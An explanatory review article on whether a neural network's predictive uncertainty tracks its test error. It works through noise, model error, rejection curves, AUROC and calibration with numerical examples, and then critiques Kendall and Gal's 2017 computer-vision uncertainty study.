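# Does a neural network's predictive uncertainty track its test error?

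## What uncertainty, error and noise mean, and how their link is measured

A neural network that classifies images usually returns a probability for every possible answer. Given a photograph, it might assign 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog". The more evenly it spreads the probabilities, the more uncertain the prediction. Many users use this uncertainty to judge how often the network will be wrong. In 2017, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal published well-known evidence that the two are correlated, but other researchers doubt that this holds in general.

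The question matters because correct labels are expensive. Measuring how often a network errs requires correct labels for data outside the training set, and in medicine these often come from highly paid experts. If high uncertainty picked out the mistakes, experts could check only the uncertain predictions. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes one such scheme, due to Candès and colleagues. It keeps the AI's labels where uncertainty is below a threshold, sends the remaining cases to experts, and uses a small number of expert labels to set the threshold.

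Schemes that rely on a model's uncertainty are only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether researchers could keep a model's labels when its confidence exceeded 0.9. On the median task, 37.6% of the items passed this threshold, and 81.5% of their labels were correct, fewer than the confidence scores implied. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 ways of estimating uncertainty in three small, older language models. The link between uncertainty and hallucination (statements unsupported by the supplied text or by what the model should have learned) varied widely between tasks and was often weak.

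### Uncertainty, error, noise and model error

A network might sort photographs of pets into cats and dogs. Some photographs are clear, but others are so blurred that they could show either animal. Suppose that, of the photographs that blur into one particular pattern of pixels, 60% show cats and 40% show dogs.

Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the network's predicted distribution over answers for one photograph, and it includes uncertainty from all causes. Test error is how far predictions are from the observed labels on data not used in training. For a classifier, it is the share of wrong answers. Predictive uncertainty can be computed for any photograph by running the network, but computing test error also requires labels.

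Even the best possible predictor, given the same pixels as the network, would have some test error, called the inherent noise. For the smear, it would predict "cat" and be wrong 40% of the time. Model error is the gap between the network's prediction and the best possible one. A network that assigns 0.9 to "cat" for the smear has model error because the correct probability is 0.6. A network that classifies a clear photograph of an unusual dog as a cat also has model error.

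Noise is inherent only relative to the inputs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a die roll, which is pure chance to someone who knows nothing about the throw but predictable from exact measurements of position and rotation. Similarly, a sharper camera would remove the noise from the blurred photographs, even though the animals would be the same.

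Model error also has more than one source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish the best possible predictor, the best predictor that the chosen type of model can represent, and the predictor that training produces. Error can arise because the type of network cannot represent the best possible predictor, or because the training data are too few or too poor for training to find the best one it can represent.

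### How error divides into noise and model error

Two formulas make this division exact, one for predicted quantities and one for predicted probabilities.

For quantities the usual measure is squared error. Suppose a second network estimates an animal's weight, and that animals in photographs like the one at hand weigh 10 kg on average with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so here it is the noise. Suppose also that training, repeated on fresh samples of photographs, gives a network that answers 9 kg half the time and one that answers 13 kg the other half. The average answer is 11 kg, which is 1 kg too high, and this systematic miss is the bias. The two answers each lie 2 kg from their own average, so their variance is 4. Then

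expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance = 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

A direct calculation gives the same result. The 9 kg answer has an expected squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, the 13 kg answer has 4 + 9 = 13, and the mean of the two is 9. The model error is the squared bias plus the variance. Training the network several times reveals the variance, because the answers differ, but not the bias, because all the answers share it.

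For probabilities the usual measure is cross-entropy. If a network gave probability q to the answer that turned out to be correct, its loss is −log q, which is small when q is near 1 and large when q is near 0. Cross-entropy is the average of this loss over the true distribution of answers. It splits as follows, with p* for the true distribution and q for the prediction:

cross-entropy(p*, q) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖q)

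H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) log p*(y)

KL(p*‖q) = Σ p*(y) log [p*(y) / q(y)]

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one answer is certain and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when two answers are equally likely. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p*. It is 0 only when the two distributions match. The entropy of the true distribution is the inherent noise, and the divergence is the model error. Four cases from the pet classifier show how noise and model error combine.

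| Photograph | True cat/dog shares | Predicted probabilities | Entropy of prediction | Noise | Model error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Clear | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Blurred | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Blurred | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

On the clear photographs, higher uncertainty goes with higher model error. On the blurred ones, higher uncertainty goes with lower model error, because the perfect prediction is the more uncertain of the two. The prediction 0.9 / 0.1 has the same uncertainty on any photograph, but its expected loss is about nine times higher on the blurred photograph than on the clear one.

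Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that both formulas are cases of a single identity, in which expected loss equals the spread in the data plus the discrepancy between prediction and truth. They interpret predictive uncertainty as the loss the network would incur if its own predicted distribution were the true one. This is the variance of the prediction for squared error and its entropy for cross-entropy. Predictive uncertainty is therefore a forecast of error that assumes the prediction is correct. In the last row of the table, the forecast is 0.33 and the actual error is 0.98. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust a model, and they cite a figure in Kendall and Gal's paper as an example of mistakenly associating uncertainty with accuracy.

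In practice, the true distribution is unknown. A test set normally has one label per input, which can show that an answer was wrong but not whether noise or the model was responsible. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, therefore recommend simulated data, where the experimenter sets the noise. Another approach is to collect many answers to the same item. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) uses disagreement among human annotators as the ground truth for noise. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, counted how often possible answers appear in text together with the subject of a question. Asked for a princess in the film *Frozen*, a model could correctly answer Elsa or Anna; the counts were 188 and 91, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63.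 In question answering, inherent noise comes mainly from ambiguous questions like this one.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Noise and model error are facts about the data and the network. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty in a prediction that people attribute to inherent noise, and epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty they attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. Either attribution may be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

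Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement. They train an ensemble, which is several networks for the same task, or they use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. They then take the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(single prediction)

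If one network assigns 0.9 to "cat" and another assigns 0.1, the average is an even split with entropy 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both networks assign 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is 0, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as noise, even if the photograph is clear.

There is some dispute about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal described it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data", but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition and the disagreement formula can give opposite results for the same case.

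### Three senses of "tracks"

The claim that uncertainty tracks error can mean different things. One meaning is that a single network is wrong more often on the photographs where its uncertainty is higher. An expert who can check only some of the predictions needs uncertainty to track error in this sense.

Uncertainty may also track error as a trend, with the averages of both falling as networks grow or receive more training data. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that uncertainty in vision and language tasks follows regular curves in model size and dataset size, much as test loss does. But uncertainty and error need not fall at the same rate. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted such curves to public families of language models. Their exponents imply that doubling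 model size cuts disagreement between models by roughly 8 to 13%, and cuts the model error that disagreement fails to reveal by roughly 15 to 20%.

The remaining sense is calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen answer. In a calibrated network, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so a user can estimate the error rate from the confidence as well as rank answers by it.

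A network can be calibrated without order, meaning that its uncertainty is no higher on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Suppose half of the photographs show cats, and a network ignores the picture and always assigns 0.5. It is right half the time, which matches its confidence, but its uncertainty is the same for every photograph and so can't help find mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a similar example of a language model that predicts each word's overall frequency regardless of context. Now suppose three networks are right 80%, 90% and 95% of the time, and each gives its own accuracy as its confidence for every photograph. They would show a perfect trend across networks and perfect calibration, but still no order within any network.

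A model can also separate its right predictions from its wrong ones even when its probabilities are badly off. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a hypothetical stock-market model that is right only 40% of the time but always gives a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who ignored every prediction at 0.4 would never lose.

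These cases are constructed, but in real networks too, uncertainty can track error better in one sense and worse in another. Galil and colleagues examined 523 image classifiers. In the DLA family of architectures, larger and more accurate networks were better at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones, but they were worse calibrated. In the XCiT family, larger networks were better calibrated but worse at this ranking.

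### Measuring the link on ten predictions

The example table ranks ten photographs from the pet classifier, five clear and five blurred, by the network's confidence, highest first. The network gets seven right. One of its three mistakes, on photograph 4, is a confident answer about a clear picture. The fifth column gives the accuracy if a user keeps only that row and the rows above it. The last column gives the accuracy for the same number of photographs if someone who knew the labels had removed the wrong answers first.

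| Photograph | Kind | Confidence | Answer | Accuracy of those kept | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 0.99 | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Clear | 0.98 | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Clear | 0.96 | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Clear | 0.95 | Wrong | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Clear | 0.92 | Right | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Blurred | 0.80 | Right | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 7 | Blurred | 0.75 | Right | 0.86 | 1.00 |
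| 8 | Blurred | 0.70 | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 9 | Blurred | 0.65 | Right | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10 | Blurred | 0.60 | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The fifth column, read from the bottom up, is a rejection curve, which shows the accuracy of the remaining predictions as the user removes the most uncertain ones. Accuracy starts at 0.70 and reaches 0.80 when half of the photographs have been removed. Real curves can be much steeper. Galil and colleagues show a small network that is about 95% accurate on a standard set of images, and 99.5% accurate on the 80% of images where it is most confident.

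The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, turns the curve into one number. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), on software that converts sentences into graphs of their meaning, describes the usual calculation, which subtracts the area for random removal from the area under the curve and divides the result by the same difference for the best possible order. In the example, the average height of the curve is 0.847, compared with 0.70 for random removal and 0.935 for the best possible order, so the PRR is (0.847 − 0.70) / (0.935 − 0.70), or about 0.62. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer is removed before any right one, 0 means that the uncertainty is no better than chance, and a negative value means that right answers tend to be removed first.

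Papers compute the PRR differently, so their values are not always comparable. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should defer, stops the curve at 50% removal so that very small sets of remaining predictions do not inflate the score. On the ten photographs, this lowers the PRR to 0.45. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) replaces the rejected predictions with correct ones and keeps them in the count, which gives 0.52.

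AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. The wrong answer on photograph 10 has higher uncertainty than all seven right answers, the one on photograph 8 has higher uncertainty than six, and the one on photograph 4 has higher uncertainty than three. The wrong answer therefore has the higher uncertainty in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for chance.

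When errors vary in size, as in predictions of animals' weights, researchers often report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) computes it between predicted variance and squared error, and notes that it stays the same if all the uncertainties are rescaled without changing their order. It therefore doesn't measure calibration. Rank correlation is also awkward when answers are only right or wrong, because many errors are then tied. On the ten photographs it is 0.42, and even a perfect order would reach only 0.80. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against using it because it was unstable on small test sets, and prefers a score based on a curve of remaining error.

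A calibration plot groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The clear photographs have an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the blurred ones have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the network is overconfident in both groups. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which is 0.13 here.

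The gap is an average, so it can be small even when individual predictions are badly wrong. Sluijterman and colleagues drew intervals meant to contain 68% of the observations, and 65% fell inside, although the intervals were too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

Improving calibration may not change how a network ranks its predictions by uncertainty. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the network's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this never changes which of two photographs is more uncertain, so the pet classifier's AUROC would stay at 0.76. With more classes, the ranking can change, and the evidence on whether it improves is mixed. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly raised AUROC on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*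 (2025) found that it improved calibration on two smaller image sets but did not bring the rejection curve closer to the best possible one.

### Three views of the link

Researchers disagree partly because they want uncertainty to track different things. Those who want to know how many answers will be wrong want it to track the whole test error, including noise, while those who want to know where the network falls short of the best predictor want it to track only model error.

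Kendall and Gal's results support the view that uncertainty follows test error. The usual argument for this view is that noise raises both. A blurred photograph, for example, spreads out a good network's prediction and makes a wrong answer more likely. Other researchers hold that the same noise hides the network's own mistakes. Tomov and colleagues found that on ambiguous questions, the common uncertainty measures were close to random as indicators of model error. A third view is that some mistakes never show up in a network's uncertainty, with or without noise. If every network in an ensemble mistakes the same clear photograph of a dog for a cat, there is no disagreement to reveal the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this shared part of the model error invisible.

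## Kendall and Gal's evidence that uncertain predictions are less accurate

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) studied two tasks in which a network makes a prediction for every pixel of a photograph. In depth regression, the network estimates how far the object in each pixel is from the camera. In semantic segmentation, it assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or car.

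Kendall and Gal's paper begins with two failures of computer vision. In May 2016, an assisted driving system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and a person died. Another system classified two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal suggested that the systems would probably have avoided both failures if they had assigned high uncertainty to their mistakes. That requires a network's uncertainty to be higher on its wrong predictions than on its right ones. The paper's main evidence that it is higher is a set of rejection curves.

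### A network that estimates its own error

An ordinary depth network returns one number for each pixel, the predicted depth ŷ. Kendall and Gal divided the last stage of the network so that it also returns a second number, s, which is the logarithm of a variance σ². Using the logarithm keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. Nobody has to label the training images with correct uncertainties. The network learns the variance from the depth labels alone, because training minimises this loss for each pixel:

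loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here y is the labelled depth. Apart from a constant, the loss is the negative log density of y under a normal distribution with mean ŷ and variance σ². A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong depth but increases ½ log σ². Without that term, the network could avoid all loss by predicting infinite variance everywhere.

Let M be the average squared residual, (y − ŷ)², over pixels that look the same to the network, where y is the label and ŷ is the prediction. The average loss over these pixels is M / (2σ²) + ½ log σ², where σ² is the predicted variance. Its derivative with respect to σ² is −M / (2σ⁴) + 1 / (2σ²), which is zero when σ² = M. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted variance equals the expected squared residual.

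In the earlier example of animals' weights, a network that predicts 13 kg has an expected squared error of 13, the sum of the noise variance, 4, and its squared bias, 9. Its average loss is lowest, at 1.78, when it predicts a variance of 13. The loss rises to 2.32 if it predicts only the noise variance, and to 2.37 if it overestimates the variance as 100.

Kendall and Gal call this variance aleatoric uncertainty, but the loss does not separate noise from model error. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the variance absorbs the whole residual. This is an advantage for someone who wants uncertainty to track the whole test error, but the network learns M from the training data, where its residuals can be much smaller than on new photographs.

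In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used the absolute residual instead of the squared one because they found that it usually works better in vision. The loss is then |y − ŷ| exp(−s) + s. This corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than the normal distribution. The same calculation shows that the best value of exp(s) is the average absolute residual, which also includes the network's bias.

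### Monte Carlo dropout and the combined variance

Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Their main network, a 103-layer DenseNet, applied dropout with probability 0.2 after each convolutional layer, and they ran it 50 times on each image. In the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, each run approximates a random draw from the networks that are plausible given the training data, so predictions should vary more between runs where the data don't settle the answer.

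Each run t returns a prediction ŷₜ and a variance σₜ². The total uncertainty is

variance ≈ [mean of ŷₜ² − (mean of ŷₜ)²] + mean of σₜ²

The part in brackets is the variance of the predictions across runs, which serves as the epistemic uncertainty. The mean of σₜ² serves as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Adding the two variances can count some model error twice. Suppose two runs predict 9 kg and 13 kg for the animals above, and correctly estimate their own expected squared errors as 5 and 13. The variance across runs is 4 and the mean predicted variance is 9, so the total is 13. But the averaged prediction, 11 kg, has an expected squared error of only 5. Each predicted variance already includes that run's distance from the truth, and the formula adds the disagreement between runs on top. An inflated total can still rank pixels correctly, but it would be a poor estimate of the size of the error.

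Dropout is also slow. The DenseNet took 150 milliseconds to process a 640 × 480 pixel image on the graphics processor of the time, and Kendall and Gal report that 50 runs often made prediction 50 times slower. Predicting a variance added almost no computation, so they recommended it for real-time use.

### The version for classification

A segmentation network gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Kendall and Gal had the network also output a variance for each score. During training, they added random noise with that variance to the scores many times, converted each noisy set into probabilities, and computed the loss from the average probability of the correct class.

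Suppose there are two classes and the network scores one 4 higher than the other, which gives the favoured class a probability of 0.98. If noise changes the gap to 8 half the time and to 0 the other half, the average probability is 0.75. The noise reduces the loss from 4.0 to 1.4 when the favoured class is wrong, and raises it from 0.02 to 0.29 when that class is right. The noise therefore lowers the average loss if the network is wrong on more than about 9% of such pixels, so training encourages high noise where mistakes are common.

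The change matters less in classification than in regression because an ordinary classifier can already express uncertainty by giving the classes similar scores. Kendall and Gal acknowledge that any classification task has uncertainty that depends on the input.

### The datasets and the gains in accuracy

CamVid contains road scenes filmed by day and at dusk, with 367 training images, 233 test images and 11 classes. NYUv2 contains 1,449 images from 464 indoor scenes, labelled with depth and 40 segmentation classes. Make3D has 400 training and 134 test images, with depths from a laser scanner. Kendall and Gal evaluated only pixels less than 70 metres away.

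The table compares ordinary networks with versions that model one or both kinds of uncertainty. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the prediction and the label share, divided by the total area they cover together, so higher is better. Relative error is the average error as a share of the true depth, and RMS error is the square root of the mean squared error. Lower is better for both.

| Task and measure | Ordinary network | Predicted variance | Dropout | Both |
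|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid segmentation, IoU (%) | 67.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| NYUv2 segmentation, IoU (%) | 36.5 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Make3D depth, relative error | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Make3D depth, RMS error | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.08 |

The gains in segmentation are less than one percentage point. On Make3D, predicting a variance reduced the relative error by about a tenth but did not reduce the RMS error, and the network with both kinds of uncertainty had the highest RMS error of the four. On NYUv2 depth, the network with both had the lowest relative error, 0.110, compared with 0.112 for predicted variance and 0.114 for dropout.

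Kendall and Gal attribute the gains mainly to what they call learned loss attenuation. Because the loss divides the residual by the variance, pixels with high predicted variance have less influence on training, so a few wrong labels harm the model less. These results are about the accuracy of the predictions, so a separate test is needed to show whether the uncertain predictions are the less accurate ones.

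### What the rejection curves show

Kendall and Gal drew rejection curves over pixels for each kind of uncertainty, in both regression and classification. In every case, accuracy rose as they removed more of the uncertain pixels. They concluded that uncertainty correlates well with accuracy "because all curves are strictly decreasing functions" of the share of pixels kept.

The curves show that uncertain pixels were less accurate on these datasets, but a decreasing curve doesn't show how strong the link is. Suppose a network is wrong on 9% of its most certain pixels, and the error rate rises steadily to 11% on its most uncertain ones. The rejection curve would still fall throughout, from 91% accuracy to 90%, but the AUROC would be about 0.52, barely better than chance.

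*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) gives a real example of a smooth curve with a moderate correlation, based on 2,878 object detections in a video. When the detections were grouped in order of increasing aleatoric uncertainty, the average error rose from each group to the next. But across individual detections, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.48, so a straight line would account for about 23% of the variation in error.

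The link between uncertainty and error can be much stronger, and it can vary between datasets. *SURE* (2026), which presents a method for matching points between images, reports rank correlations between uncertainty and each predicted match's distance from the true match. On the MegaDepth dataset, the correlations were 0.79 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.67 for aleatoric uncertainty. On ScanNet, they were 0.84 for epistemic but only 0.25 for aleatoric, probably because the images differed from the training data. Both aleatoric correlations are positive, so rejection curves alone could have made the aleatoric estimate look dependable on both datasets.

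Kendall and Gal also found that the curves for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were very similar when they modelled each alone. They inferred that the two rank pixels similarly, and suggested that each compensates for the absence of the other. The best value of the variance includes the squared bias, so a predicted variance can reflect some model error even without dropout. This partly explains the similarity, but not why dropout alone should identify noisy pixels.

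Similar curves are also weak evidence that two uncertainty estimates rank pixels similarly. Each estimate could place half of the mistakes among the most uncertain pixels, but a different half, and the curves would be identical. The correlation between the two estimates is a direct comparison. It was 0.45 in *SURE*'s results on MegaDepth, and close to zero for every combination of dataset and model in the video study. These figures do not refute Kendall and Gal, because their claim about compensation concerns networks that estimate only one uncertainty, and both of these methods estimate the two together. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that Kendall and Gal's framework is still widely used, and that many studies have found that the two estimates are entangled.

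In depth regression, distance may explain part of the link between uncertainty and error. Kendall and Gal observed higher aleatoric uncertainty for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, all places where depth networks often fail. In *HybridFlow*, Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) trained a newer depth network with the same kind of variance loss and found that its map of aleatoric uncertainty closely resembled its map of predicted depth. If errors grow with distance, a user could get a falling rejection curve just by discarding the pixels with the greatest predicted depth. The uncertainty estimate would still be useful, but it would contain little information beyond the depth prediction. Comparing the uncertainty-based curve with one that removes pixels by predicted depth would show how much the variance adds.

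Kendall and Gal also tested calibration. They used calibration plots for segmentation, and for depth they counted how many residuals fell within various ranges of the predicted distribution. Modelling either kind of uncertainty, or both, brought the results closer to perfect calibration.

### Less training data and unfamiliar images

Rejection curves compare predictions within one network. To compare uncertainty between networks, Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, half or all of each dataset. They also tested some of them on NYUv2, whose indoor scenes look very different from the outdoor scenes in Make3D and CamVid. The table shows averages over all test pixels. The epistemic values for CamVid are in thousandths, and the scales for the two tasks are not comparable.

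| Training data | Test data | Error or accuracy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | RMS 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | RMS 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | RMS 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | Not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | Not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | IoU 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
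| Half of CamVid | CamVid | IoU 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | IoU 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | Not reported | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | Not reported | 0.264 | 11.8 |

On Make3D, squared error fell by 55% and epistemic variance by 64% between the smallest and the largest training set. On CamVid, epistemic variance also fell as accuracy rose. Each dataset had only three training sizes, so the results show the direction of the trend more reliably than its shape.

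Aleatoric uncertainty did not follow the error in this comparison. It stayed near 0.5 on Make3D and was highest for the network trained on half of the data, although the network trained on a quarter of the data made larger errors. It therefore gave almost no information about the relative accuracy of the three networks. Yet the rejection curves had shown error falling as the pixels with the highest aleatoric uncertainty were removed, so this uncertainty tracked error from pixel to pixel but not from one training size to another.

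The predicted variance absorbs model error, but probably only the error that shows up as residuals on the training images. A network with few training images can fit them closely and still make large errors on new ones, in which case its test error rises without a rise in its predicted variance.

Kendall and Gal reported uncertainties but no errors on NYUv2, so the experiment does not show whether uncertainty tracked error on unfamiliar images. They could not easily have measured segmentation error, because the 11 street classes of CamVid do not match the 40 indoor classes of NYUv2. For depth, they could have used NYUv2's labels to make the comparison. The network trained on all of Make3D had an epistemic variance of 4.87 on NYUv2. Two networks tested on Make3D had variances on either side of that value, with RMS errors of 4.62 and 5.76, but the paper does not indicate whether the first network's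 error on NYUv2 was between those two errors.

Some of the results on NYUv2 also disagree with the paper's summary, where Kendall and Gal state that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on examples unlike the training data. They repeat the claim without qualification on their conference poster. The claim holds for depth, where aleatoric variance fell slightly. In segmentation, the aleatoric entropy of the network trained on all of CamVid more than doubled, from 0.111 on CamVid to 0.264 on NYUv2. A reviewer for the conference, NIPS (2017), noticed the difference between the two tasks and asked for an explanation.

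An argument by Jordahn and colleagues may explain this. In a classifier, the same scores determine both the answer and its uncertainty. If the scores change smoothly, the classifier must give an uncertain prediction for an image that falls between two classes. A regression network returns its variance separately from its prediction, so the variance can stay low wherever the image falls. On this account, a classifier's entropy can rise on some unfamiliar images even though the images aren't noisy.

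Epistemic uncertainty was higher on NYUv2 than on the original test sets in every comparison, as Kendall and Gal expected. With more training data, epistemic uncertainty on NYUv2 fell from 15.0 to 4.87 for depth but rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8, for segmentation. This is compatible with their more careful statement that additional data explain away epistemic uncertainty only for inputs like those in the training set.

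### How well dropout measures epistemic uncertainty

All of the epistemic results depend on Monte Carlo dropout, which is only an approximation. One NIPS reviewer pointed out that it omits the error that arises because training rarely finds the network with the lowest possible loss. This error may matter as much as noise or a shortage of data. The reviewer recommended accepting the paper but thought it did not fully answer the question in its title. Another reviewer asked about classes that are rare in a large dataset, where predictions may be poor and estimates of epistemic uncertainty unstable.

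Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, described the earlier results as mainly qualitative and compared dropout with ensembles on two tasks. The first was depth completion, in which a network receives a photograph and depth measurements for a small share of the pixels, and estimates the depth of the rest. The second was the segmentation of street scenes. To make the tasks hard, they trained the networks only on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. The segmentation networks scored an IoU of 40 to 44%, compared with 76% for the same type of network trained on real streets.

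To measure how closely uncertainty tracked error, Gustafsson and colleagues calculated the area between each rejection curve and the curve for the best possible order. Both ensembles and dropout came closer to the best order with more ensemble members or dropout runs, but ensembles were consistently better. The methods differed more clearly in calibration, which in depth completion improved as the ensemble grew but worsened with more dropout runs. They attribute the advantage of ensembles to their random starting points, which lead training to several different solutions, but add that careful tuning might close the gap for dropout on a particular task.

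A more basic problem is that dropout can fail to become more uncertain where there is no training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to points from a known curve and left a gap in the middle of the training data. They compared dropout with two methods that model uncertainty more directly: a Gaussian process, which defines a probability distribution over curves, and a Bayesian neural network, which draws many sets of weights that fit the data. Both became more uncertain inside the gap, but the uncertainty from dropout stayed almost constant, whether there were 15, 50 or 150 training points.

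In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside a region without training data, but its uncertainty was no higher there than elsewhere. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did rise in that region, which agrees with the advantage of ensembles in vision. The results show that dropout variance can stay constant even where errors are large, a possibility that the average values for NYUv2 could not rule out. They do not show that dropout fails in large vision networks, because the networks tested had only two hidden layers and the tasks were simple.

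### Problems with the variance loss

The predicted variance also has problems, starting with loss attenuation. During training, each prediction is corrected with a strength proportional to (ŷ − y) / σ². Suppose a network's error is 0.1 on an easy pixel and 1 on a difficult one, and its predicted variances equal the squared errors, 0.01 and 1. The correction then has a strength of 10 for the easy pixel and 1 for the difficult one. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the strengths would be 0.1 and 1, so training would concentrate on the difficult pixel.

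Kendall and Gal considered this weighting a benefit because it reduces the influence of wrong labels. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed that the weighting can also stop a network from learning things that are difficult but not noisy. They trained a network to fit a sine curve with very little noise. With a squared-error loss, it learned the whole curve in 100,000 updates, but with the variance loss it still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million.

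The failure reinforces itself because a network that starts with a poor fit in some region can best lower its loss by predicting a high variance there. The high variance weakens the corrections, so the fit stays poor. In the sine experiment, the weighting had the same effect as drawing points from that region about a hundred times less often.

A strong link between uncertainty and error need not mean that such a network is good. Its variance is high exactly where its predictions are bad, so its rejection curve could look excellent even though the loss helped to create those errors.

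In a simulation of a sliding object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the network had in effect ignored the most important data, the cases in which the object interacted with its surroundings, by predicting high uncertainty for them. To correct this, they multiplied each point's loss by σ^(2β), where σ is the predicted standard deviation, and treated the multiplier as a constant when computing gradients. A β of 0 leaves the original loss unchanged, and a β of 1 gives the prediction the same gradient as squared error. With β at 0.5, the RMS error in the simulation fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064.

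The variance loss reduced accuracy much less on NYUv2 depth, one of the datasets in the 2017 paper. Seitzer and colleagues measured an RMS error of 0.385 with the original variance loss, 0.379 with β at 0.5, and 0.378 with squared error alone. An absolute-error loss without a variance also gave 0.385. The variance loss therefore did not produce the gain in accuracy that Kendall and Gal had reported.

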